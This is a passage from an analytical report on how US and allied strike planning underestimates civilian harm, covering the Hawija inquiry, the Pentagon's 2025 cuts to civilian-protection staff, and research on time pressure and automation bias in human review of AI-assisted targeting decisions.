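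According to The Intercept (2022), military documents put the amount of explosive material at more than 18,000 kilograms. Central Command's chief of targets insisted in an email that the strike had followed procedure, and said that his staff had spent hours on the collateral damage estimate. He may well have been right, but more time would not have helped much if the analysts used a method that excluded the main danger.

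The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is an exact figure, because explosives may not all detonate together and analysts rarely know exactly how much is there. A rough warning is much easier to produce. A 2,000-pound bomb contains about 430 kilograms of explosive, so the factory held roughly 42 times as much. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows approximately with the cube root of the charge, so the dangerous radius would be about 3.5 times that of a single bomb, and the area about 12 times as large. This calculation would have shown that an estimate based only on the bombs was far too low, although it would not have predicted 70 deaths.

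If a target contains toxic chemicals, or an attack could burst a dam, specialist agencies already estimate the consequences, and the analyst adds their casualty figure to the total. Large stores of explosives could get similar treatment, at least in deliberate targeting.

The problem recurred in Mosul in March 2017, when a coalition strike set off explosives in a building. The coalition military command's *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (CJTF-OIR, 2017) found that the building's collapse killed two Islamic State snipers and 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. Four more civilians died next door.

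### Relying on an ally's intelligence

The Netherlands set up an independent commission on Hawija in 2020 under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. It reported in January 2025.

Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) reports that the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, selected and developed the coalition's targets, then passed some to other countries to attack. The Netherlands had a "red card holder", an officer who could refuse a target on behalf of his government. But the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the factory and could not verify what the Americans told them. The red card holder also had no Dutch military lawyer with him to give advice. The Dutch military had foreseen the difficulty and written doctrine about it in late 2014,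 but made no practical changes before the strike.

The commission concluded that the American intelligence was incomplete and inaccurate, according to NL Times. It also found that the Dutch military knew that the factory held a large quantity of explosives and that many civilians might die. The missing intelligence therefore explains only part of the decision. An officer who knew about the explosives had good reason to ask how far the blast might reach and who lived within that range, even if he could not check the answers.

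The commission found that the pilot had no say in whether to abort the mission, so the pilot was not a further safeguard. Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister at the time, had told parliament that the pilot could have aborted if worried about the risks (Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025)).

After the attack, the commander of the Dutch detachment ticked a box indicating that he did not suspect civilian harm, because he had seen no "hard evidence". An American inquiry judged the reports of civilian casualties credible but could not confirm the number, according to U.S. Central Command. Dutch F-16s returned the next day and found more damage than expected, according to a document from the Dutch defence operations centre (Defensie Operatiecentrum, 2016). The Dutch public learned of their country's role in 2019 from the news organisations NOS and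 NRC.

In March 2025, Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans accepted all the commission's recommendations and apologised for the harm to civilians. Just Security reports that the military had already improved its access to intelligence and legal advice in the months after the strike by placing Dutch staff in the right headquarters. Brekelmans also planned to seek letters of intent from the country's usual military partners, so that they agree on how to limit and report civilian harm before a coalition begins. The ministry introduced a test of what information it can publish before, during and after an operation.

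These changes should make it easier for a Dutch officer to question a target. But Brekelmans acknowledged that countries outside the Five Eyes would probably still depend on others for intelligence. To check that intelligence independently, Dutch analysts would need another source, such as a Dutch reconnaissance flight or a commercial satellite image, and time to use it.

Later that month, the ministry found a video from the day after the attack. The military had claimed that the video was overwritten because it showed nothing important, but it clearly showed the destruction. The commission issued an addendum to its report in January 2026, and the government apologised to the civilians of Hawija the same month. In April, a further report accused the government of ignoring available information to avoid paying compensation, according to NL Times' *Hawija*.

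### A low estimate for the wrong building

The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. In such cases, an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians can be misleading even if it is correct.

Suppose the warehouse in the example has become a clinic, with 40 patients and staff inside at night. The target record still describes an ammunition store, so the analyst does not count these people. The night estimate remains 6, and better data on the apartment block or the school would not correct it. Detonating the bomb inside the target protects the neighbours but makes the attack deadlier for the people in the clinic.

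The wrong record also lowers the level of approval required. If the analyst knew about the 40 people but still believed the building had a military use, the estimate would be 46, which would meet the casualty threshold for sending the decision to Washington. With the false record, the estimate stays below that threshold, and the local commander can approve the strike.

According to the 2015 edition, positive identification is not primarily the analyst's job. This division of labour is sensible, since someone trained in weapon effects may know little about how people use a particular building. But a commander who hears a "low" estimate of civilian harm may mistake it for a judgement on the whole strike, including the target's identity.

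Analysts can still catch some of these errors, because they look closely at recent pictures of the site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want them to identify what each part of a target does, since protected places sometimes stand inside military bases. An analyst who notices ambulances outside the supposed ammunition store should question the identification before continuing the estimate. But a trained imagery analyst is supposed to judge what nearby buildings are for, and whether people could be living in them, only "if time permits".

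## Civilian protection staff and learning from past strikes

Finding out who uses a building takes time, and the people who assemble target folders, estimate blast effects and give legal advice usually have other work to finish first. In 2022 the Pentagon began creating posts for specialists whose main job was to learn about civilians in war zones and investigate how attacks affected them. According to ProPublica, about 200 people eventually did this work. Most of the posts have disappeared since early 2025.

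### What the specialists add

Suppose again that the warehouse in the port town has become a clinic. Lawyers start from the target folder, but a civilian-harm specialist starts by finding out where people in the town live, go to school, get water and see a doctor. She may find the clinic on a health ministry's list or in a message from an aid group. Neither source comes from MIDB, so comparing either one with the target list is an independent check.

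Civilian protection staff can do much of their work before a war, when nobody is waiting for a decision. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) assigned this work to "civilian environment teams" at the department's major commands. Each team was eventually to have four members, such as an intelligence analyst, an expert on the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. An engineer might notice that a power station on the target list also runs the pumps for a city's drinking water.

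A good map of civilian life is of little use if it is kept in a separate system, as the analyst's note on Minab reportedly was. The Pentagon therefore also planned to add such information, including the locations and movements of aid organisations, to MIDB and MARS.

Other specialists work in red teams, which challenge the identification of a target, or in civilian harm assessment cells, which investigate reports of harm after a strike. These assessments can also help prevent errors in later strikes. If investigators find that planners hit a school because its record was ten years old, staff can look for other records that old. Investigators therefore need to establish why the strike went wrong as well as how many people died.

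### The weaknesses behind the reform

Congress ordered an outside assessment of how the Pentagon dealt with civilian casualties, and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published it in January 2022. RAND found that intelligence staff concentrated on the enemy, which left few resources for understanding the civilians nearby. Many of the staff assigned to civilian harm issues had little training in them. Commands also tended to demand more proof than their official standard required before accepting a report of civilian deaths, and they often rejected reports without consulting outside sources. RAND considered the commands preparing for a major war especially unready to deal with civilian harm.

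In 2021, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Central Command followed the targeting rules before strikes but kept incomplete records on civilian casualties. Because of those gaps, the command could not show that its units had followed policy, and it could not learn properly from their mistakes.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the action plan five months after the Kabul strike, the same month RAND published its assessment. His staff drew on nine earlier studies and adopted 61 of their 68 recommendations, according to GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024). The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the Pentagon planned to complete by September 2025.

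In December 2023, Austin turned much of the plan into standing orders with Instruction 3000.17, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). Commands must set criteria for positive identification that cover a target's location and use. They must also keep no-strike lists and give aid groups and others a way to nominate places for them.

If a command learns that it may have killed or injured civilians, it must promptly assess the report. Assessors decide whether its operations "more likely than not" caused the harm, and they do not need to examine imagery to conclude that the operations did. This makes it harder to dismiss a family's account merely because no drone filmed the strike. The instruction also applies to secret operations.

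In a large war, a command may assess a series of attacks together instead of one strike at a time. This saves work, and may be the only practical way to estimate the harm from thousands of strikes. But planners cannot identify which records were wrong from an estimate that 300 civilians died in a month of bombing.

### What existed by early 2025

The army-run Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was the hub for this work. It trains staff, advises commands, collects lessons and can send experts to an operation. It opened in April 2023 with five military staff under Michael McNerney, who had led the RAND assessment. Over six months in 2024, it gave basic training to 111 people from across the government, according to the Department of Defense's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* (2025). Its staff also began working with other agencies on gaps in collateral damage estimation, including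 secondary explosions, which the method had left out at Hawija nine years earlier.

By January 2025 the Center had about 40 people, including contractors. Elsewhere, Central Command had brought red team members and civilian environment analysts into targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

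The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed all 133 actions and judged that, by February 2025, the Pentagon had "mostly completed" seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed four. An appendix to the evaluation lists six as mostly completed and five as partly completed. Both counts overstate how much was finished, because the inspectors gave credit for work that was on track, or behind schedule but likely to finish by the deadline.

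Much of the completed work consisted of policies and revised manuals. Only three of ten major commands could show that they had at least partly covered civilian life in their war plans, and few had practised using their assessment cells. A shared database of civilian harm was due in October 2025, but user tests had found it unusable. The inspectors also faulted the senior committee in charge for taking until December 2024 to decide who was responsible for each action.

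One unfinished action concerned how much certainty positive identification requires. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had standardised the words intelligence staff use for levels of confidence, but had not set the level an officer needs before approving a strike. It told the inspectors that the plan had only asked it to standardise the words. That may be a fair reading of the plan, but without a set level, two commands can use the same words and still require very different evidence before they attack.

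### The cuts

In February 2025, the army secretary and the acting head of the Pentagon's policy office separately proposed eliminating or greatly shrinking the Center. The army also wanted to abolish the action plan and Instruction 3000.17. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General, but the programme shrank anyway. Funding for the database stopped, staff left or moved to other jobs, and the senior committee did not meet again. One command had largely given up its specialists and their duties by March 2025. The army stopped paying for red team instructors because the courses fell below the funding threshold, according to the Joint Staff.

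The best-documented staff cut is at the Center, which had nine people left by the end of September 2025. The Department of War describes this as a reduction of about two thirds, but a drop from 40 to nine is 78%.

The figures for the whole military come from former staff and unnamed officials. According to Straight Arrow News, former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of the mission was gone and that most commands had no more than one adviser left. These numbers are roughly consistent, since a 90% cut to 200 posts leaves 20, and if nine of those are at the Center, 11 remain for the commands and everyone else.

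Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, cites The Economist as reporting that the team was reduced to a third of its former size, and says the losses were heaviest among planners and staff inside strike cells. Both staffing figures may be right if they describe different dates. According to a U.S. Senate letter (2026), the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs many of the most secret raids and strikes, lost its entire civilian-harm office.

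The number of specialists could greatly affect review time. Suppose a command has a week to check 300 targets and each specialist works 40 hours. Ten specialists could spend 80 minutes on each target, while one could spend only eight. The lone specialist would probably check only the most worrying targets and miss many outdated records.

### What the law still requires

A defense secretary can drop the action plan because it is policy, but two requirements are harder to remove because Congress wrote them into law. A note to section 134 of Title 10 of the US Code requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The policy must cover subjects such as investigating allegations, giving the public a way to report harm, and sharing lessons. Section 184 requires the defense secretary to operate the Center and lists its tasks. In May 2025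 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal section 184.

The Pentagon wrote Instruction 3000.17 to satisfy the first of these laws. The secretary can replace it, but the replacement would have to meet the same legal requirements. Until then, commands must still assess reports of harm and maintain their no-strike lists, even without specialists to do it.

The inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own instruction, because it lacked many of the staff and tools it had set up to carry it out. The Center also lacked the database meant to help it with three of its nine legal tasks. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* treats this as a finding that the Pentagon is breaking the law. That goes somewhat further than the inspectors' wording, though they rejected the Pentagon's main legal defence.

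In December 2025, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the Pentagon satisfied section 134 because it had named a senior official, and section 184 because the Center still had full-time staff. The inspectors replied that the official must also make sure the policy works, and that Colby had not explained how nine people would do everything the law requires of the Center. They wanted a plan that set out the staff and tools needed and the risks of going without them, but Colby did not think one was necessary. He promised a review of the Center by the end of January 2026 and a review of the wider policy by the end of the year.

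### The argument over the cuts

The Pentagon and the White House did not answer ProPublica's questions, so the reasons for the cuts have to be inferred from officials' other statements. In September 2025 Hegseth promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and he has repeatedly criticised restrictive rules of engagement for slowing down soldiers. Colby wrote that the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

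Another argument against the programme is that it duplicated existing safeguards. Commanders already have a legal duty to take feasible precautions, with lawyers, intelligence analysts and collateral damage specialists to help them. The Joint Staff told the inspectors that the Pentagon already complied with federal law and that the plan was meant to expand those efforts. The plan includes a statement that its measures are not legally required. Some of the programme was also plainly bureaucratic, with 133 actions and a tracking system whose data a Pentagon official called incomplete and inaccurate. A new secretary could reasonably have simplified it.

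But those who call this work duplication overlook that a commander who is legally bound to protect a clinic still needs someone to tell him that it exists. Lawyers and intelligence staff were already part of the targeting system before the strikes on Kunduz, Hawija and Kabul, and in each case the people deciding lacked or overlooked important information. The argument about speed applies more to a red team that can delay an urgent strike than to an analyst who maps a city months before a war, but the cuts reportedly affected both planners and strike cells.

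General Erik Kurilla, who then led Central Command, and General C.Q. Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, opposed the cuts, according to Politico's *Hegseth ignored military officials when he slashed offices that limit risk*. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspectors that losing the specialists endangered missions and troops as well as civilians, partly because striking the wrong target wastes munitions.

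At a House hearing in May 2026, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the armed services committee, told the army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm", according to Army Times (2026). Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of harm assessments, called the inspector general's evaluation a "whitewash", The Intercept (2026) reports. One day after the evaluation's date, the commander of the Iran war said the US had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, which the unfinished database might have helped it do.

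Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in 2026 that the command was working to improve civilian protection, and in October it hosted a symposium with technical experts and allies, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A symposium can spread good practice, but it doesn't replace an analyst who checks targets every day.

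### How good is the evidence that such staff reduce harm?

Nobody has shown how many lives these specialists save. GAO recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set goals and measure the plan's effects, partly because some officials did not know what would count as improvement. The Pentagon rejected the recommendation, so it could count policies, courses and posts but had no agreed way to tell whether they made strikes safer.

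In an army exercise, staff tried an AI assistant that the Center had developed. The assistant draws on the Center's guidance and helps staff analyse information about civilians. With it, they validated such information in 97% less time, according to the Department of War. The time saved could make up for some of the lost staff, but the department does not report whether the faster checks caught as many errors, which matters more than speed.

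There is some indirect evidence from Afghanistan that tracking civilian casualties helps reduce them. NATO's command there set up a cell to track civilian casualties in 2008, shortly before deaths from air attacks fell, but nobody can separate the cell's effect from the effects of tighter rules and extra troops.

*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the recent cuts have contributed to more civilian casualties. That is plausible, but a rise in deaths is weak evidence for it because the United States also went to war with Iran and carried out many more strikes. A fair comparison would look at civilians killed per strike on similar targets before and after the cuts, and account for looser rules of engagement. Senators and aid groups have asked whether the cuts contributed to the Minab strike (Defense One, 2026).

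The case for civilian protection staff rests mainly on how past strikes went wrong. Investigators have repeatedly found that checking a different source or asking an awkward question could have revealed the error, and these posts existed to do both. This is good evidence that the work addresses a real weakness, but it does not show how often any given number of advisers would find the error in time.

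Commands could learn more by logging every target that a specialist questions, what the specialist suspected and what later evidence showed. If specialists challenged 50 targets out of 1,000 and ten turned out to be homes or clinics, their value would be obvious. Hegseth's complaint about delay would have more support if they challenged 200 and were wrong every time. A database of civilian harm would not be enough to judge the specialists' value, because it would not record the casualties they prevented.

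## How review time affects the detection of errors

A specialist who has eight minutes for each target will probably catch fewer errors than one who has 80, but not necessarily only a tenth as many. Psychologists call the general pattern the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Heitz's 2014 research review, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes it as seemingly inescapable in animals from insects to primates.

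In 1977 the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren argued that researchers should plot the full curve of accuracy against time, because a single average speed and score are much less informative. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* describes three parts of his curve: accuracy stays at chance until a minimum time has passed, rises steeply over a short range of times, and then levels off at a ceiling.

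To trace such a curve, experimenters often control the moment at which people answer. A participant looks at a picture, waits for a tone and then has to respond within about 300 milliseconds. By moving the tone, the experimenter can find out how much the participant knows after half a second, one second or two seconds. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives the equation that researchers have widely used for the result:

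accuracy = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) if t is greater than δ, and otherwise 0

Here t is the time, δ is the minimum time, β sets how quickly accuracy rises and λ is the maximum accuracy. An accuracy of 0 means the person is guessing.

### A simple model of target review

A simpler version of the equation can describe a reviewer who is looking for an error in a target folder:

P(t) = Pmax(1 − e^(−t/τ))

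- P(t) is the chance that the reviewer catches an existing error within t minutes.
- Pmax is the chance that the reviewer would catch it with unlimited time.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) sets the pace. After τ minutes, the reviewer has reached about 63% of Pmax.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

This curve comes from a model, not from measurements of targeting staff. Nobody seems to have published a measured curve for them, and psychologists mostly use the original equation for judgements that take a second or two. The model helps show which assumptions matter.

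Suppose a command has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and 10 of them are wrong. Pmax is 0.9 and τ is 20 minutes. Each target gets one reviewer, and the reviewers work without a break.

| Staffing or pace | Minutes per target | Chance of catching each error | Errors missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 reviewers | 86 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 30 reviewers | 43 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 10 reviewers | 14 | 46% | 5.4 |
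| 20 seconds per target | 0.33 | 1.5% | 9.9 |

Increasing the number of reviewers from 10 to 30 catches between three and four more errors, while adding another 30 catches only about one more. At 20 seconds per target, nearly all the errors get through. One person working at that pace could review the whole list in under six hours, so the command would nominally have a human check on every target with almost no staff.

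The model overestimates how many errors short reviews catch because it leaves out the minimum time a reviewer needs before she can notice anything. If she needs five minutes to open the folder and load the images, 10 reviewers miss 6.6 errors instead of 5.4, and a 20-second review catches none.

Pmax depends on what the reviewer can see. If she has only the faulty record, as the reviewers in the Belgrade case did, Pmax is close to zero. With a Pmax of 0.05, 30 reviewers would catch 0.4 of the 10 errors on average, and unlimited time would raise that only to 0.5. If a good second source raised Pmax to 0.9, 10 reviewers would catch 4.6.

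But using the second source also takes time. A reviewer who has only 20 seconds to look at a recent satellite picture is hardly better off than one without the picture. Reviewers therefore need both time and independent information, since each has little value without some of the other.

### Accepting and rejecting a machine's advice

The model assumes that reviewers judge independently, but they may not when a decision support system has already described or recommended the target. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. A reviewer who approves a clinic as a target after software has labelled it an ammunition store makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks the clinic because the software gave no warning makes an error of omission.

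People can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's advice, even with evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training that made reviewers suspicious of all software could therefore also lead to deaths.

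Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information, is one reason to expect automation bias to get worse when people are rushed. People often start from the first answer they see and then adjust it, which takes effort. If they run out of time, they may stop adjusting too early and end up close to that first answer.

### Experiments that put people in a hurry

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with members of the public recruited online. Participants played doctors choosing medicine for a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules, and a participant who worked through the rules could always find the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one about 20% and a wrong one about 20%.

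In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Half of the groups saw a countdown that recommended 60 seconds per alien, but they could take longer. One group got no advice, one saw the AI's advice along with the question, one had to answer before seeing the advice, and a fourth got a mixture. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with half a point for the second-best medicine.

| When the advice appeared | Seconds per alien, without and with countdown | Score, without and with countdown | Followed wrong or second-best advice, without and with countdown |
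|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86, 44 | 0.66, 0.51 | does not apply |
| With the question | 76, 41 | 0.77, 0.74 | 41%, 59% |
| After a first answer | 79, 55 | 0.79, 0.76 | 36%, 44% |

People with a countdown who saw the AI's advice immediately followed much more of its bad advice than people without one, yet their average score barely fell. The AI was right often enough that copying it made up for most of the effect of having less time to think. Its advice raised scores by 11 points out of 100 without a countdown and by 23 points with one. A commander who looked only at average performance would conclude that the AI had solved the problem of haste, even though hurried reviewers were worse at catching its mistakes.

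A smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, gave a weaker result. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. Those who saw the advice with the question followed bad advice 51% of the time without the countdown and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was probably small because people who had worked with the countdown kept up the same pace after it was removed.

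Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in a task closer to military work. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid, and the experimenters varied the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants depended on the aid more under time pressure, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Whether haste does harm therefore depends partly on how reliable the software is, which is hard to judge in a hurry.

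The experiment closest to strike planning came from the MIT laboratory where Mary Cummings studied how people work with automated planning aids. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly MIT students, to match Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask a program for a plan. The program's plans always met the fixed requirements, such as the right type of warhead, but were usually not the best available.

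The 16 people in the analysis each did the task twice, with five minutes per round. In one round, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, so the planner had 90 seconds to rework the plan. The odds of calling on the program were about twice as high in that round, though with so few people the true increase could be anywhere from 16% to 242%. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the rounds.

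Some participants had refused to use a program they did not know, and they seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. In interviews afterwards, several said that they should have used it after the change but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best performer in the hurried round let the program make a plan and then improved it by changing a pair of assignments. Time pressure increased the use of the program overall, but some people who could have benefited from it still didn't use it. The extra use did no visible harm, and it may have made up for the lost time. However, the worst this program could do was give the planners a mediocre plan, whereas a targeting aid can recommend a strike on a school.

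### Experts under time pressure

Students and online volunteers may copy a machine because they don't know the task, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images alone and then, two weeks later, did so again with an AI's estimate. In each round, they judged half of the images under a time limit.

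The AI improved the experts' performance on average. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI accepted a wrong estimate from it. Earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Researchers commonly measure such influence by how far a person moves towards the advice. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 60% and she settles on 40%, she has moved halfway, or 0.5. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which probably analyses the same 560 AI-assisted estimates with a similar measure, found an average reliance of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The experts' confidence in their answers hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. If targeting staff are similar,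 asking hurried reviewers how confident they are will not reveal that they are relying more on the software.

Some studies find that time pressure reduces reliance on automation or has no consistent effect on it. Rosbach and colleagues cite 2022 work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. Swaroop and colleagues summarise experiments by Cao and colleagues in which participants always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Having less time to study the question had no consistent effect on participants' reliance on the AI, but having less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually reduced it.

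People in a hurry may tend to stay with whatever answer they already have, which would reconcile most of these results. That answer is the machine's if they see it first, or their own if they have already committed to one. This fits the alien experiment, in which the countdown had a much larger effect on people who saw the advice immediately. The explanation is still a guess, because the studies also differed in their tasks, time limits and quality of advice. If it is right, a shorter review is most dangerous where staff begin with the software's recommendation.

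### Advice that nobody can check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied people who had no time limit on their decisions. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A robot then agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could change the answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

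The experimenters reminded participants beforehand that mistakes could kill children, and the robot said that it could be wrong. Even so, when the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the 423 in the second, which ran online, did so 67.3% of the time. Across these disagreements, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Participants still reversed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

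These figures are limited evidence about military targeting. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does not resemble military procedure, and their participants were not soldiers. The participants were also only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves. It is reasonable for someone who is nearly guessing to defer to a partner he believes is competent. The participants' mistake was to believe in the robot's competence without evidence, and they could not correct it because nobody told them which answers had been right. Targeting staff can also lack this feedback, since a strike on the wrong building can still count as a hit.

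The experiment also shows why unlimited time may not help. Participants could view the image for as long as they wanted, but the symbol was no longer visible. In the model, their fading memory of the symbol limited Pmax, so more viewing time could add very little.

People do not defer to machines on every subject. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a program could understand morality, and none of those whom the robot advised reported following it blindly, though such reports may not reflect what influenced them. A person could plausibly think that a machine should not decide what is right and still believe it about what a building is. Software that makes only factual claims may therefore meet less resistance, although a false claim about a building can also determine the moral decision.

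### The public and the cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy planes by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times and then judged ten planes, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After each answer, most of them received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

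Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23% of the time. Among those who got advice from the AI, the probability of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A short introductory course could in theory make users more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. Self-confidence also mattered, as people who had failed every practice round followed the AI more readily than those who had got them all right.

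Respondents switched more often in the harder rounds, but this does not isolate the effect of time, because difficulty depended on both the seconds available and how much of the aircraft the picture hid. Switching is also not always a mistake, since good advice should change a person's mind. On average, respondents got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had little judgement of their own to give up.

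In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rate was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when told that the AI had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told that it was still in training. The description made little difference among the young members of the public.

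Cadets and the public showed similar algorithm aversion, failing to adopt correct AI advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds respectively. These percentages may overstate how often people rejected good advice, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of these rounds. That makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516.

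The result is encouraging about future officers but does not prove that military training caused it. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, while the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. Statistical adjustment reduces the effect of such differences but may not remove it completely. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish why the cadets did better.

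A cadet at a computer can disagree with the AI without risk, but a captain who questions a recommended target may delay an operation and have to explain himself to a colonel. Tests of individuals also cannot measure harm caused by a military's procedures. Kahn and colleagues note that if those procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the harm comes from the organisation and not from anyone's bias.

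None of these experiments had trained targeting staff check realistic target folders under different time limits. The cadets are from the right profession and the pathologists are experts in their own task, but neither group had to work out from several sources whether a building had changed use. The studies are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size. They make it likely that hurried reviewers rely more on advice they see first and that expertise offers some protection, but they can't be used to estimate how many errors a commander's staff will miss at five minutes per target.

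### What extra time does by itself

If haste increases people's reliance on a machine, slowing them down should reduce that reliance. Some evidence supports this. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time on a task anchored less on the AI's recommendation and used more of their own knowledge.

But people do not always use extra time to look for errors. In the main alien experiment, participants without a countdown spent 76 seconds on each puzzle when the advice came with the question, and still followed 41% of the bad advice. In a study of medical record-keeping by Levy and colleagues, people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong, but were less accurate on those cases. They may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to find it.

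When people see advice can matter as much as how much time they have. In the mixed group of the alien experiment, participants with a strong tendency to follow bad advice scored about 55% on hard questions under time pressure when the advice came with the question, and 70% when they had to answer first. Answering first also took them longer, so the improvement came from the order and the extra time together. On easy questions, or for people who were already sceptical, answering first made less difference and mostly added time.

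The smaller alien experiment suggests that people who get used to working quickly under time pressure may also keep doing so when they have more time. That test lasted only 20 minutes, so it provides little evidence about people who have worked at high speed for weeks. Still, a commander who doubles the time per target should check whether reviewers are using it, because they may keep approving targets at the old pace and spend the rest of the time waiting or doing other work.

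A mandatory pause can therefore give a reviewer time to consult an available second source, or allow new information to arrive, as another day might have done in Belgrade. If the reviewer has only the software's summary, the pause mostly delays the same decision.

### Tired reviewers, rare errors and false alarms

The worked example assumes that 30 people review targets for 24 hours without a break, which nobody can do well. If fatigue doubled τ to 40 minutes, they would miss about four errors instead of two. If they worked in three eight-hour shifts of ten instead, each target would get 14 minutes, and they would miss more than five. Both numbers depend on invented assumptions, but the command would still have to choose between tired reviewers and less time per target. A schedule that counts every hour of a 24-hour day as equally good review time hides that choice.

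Attention can fade long before a person is exhausted. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Attention may well decline more slowly when people review target folders, because the work is more varied. But approving similar folders all day at a few seconds each is more like Mackworth's test than an investigation.

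Rare errors are harder to find than common ones, even when they are equally visible. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published an experiment in which people searched for tools in cluttered pictures similar to luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the worked example, 1% of the targets are wrong. Hamre put the rate for the 1999 air campaign at about 0.1%.

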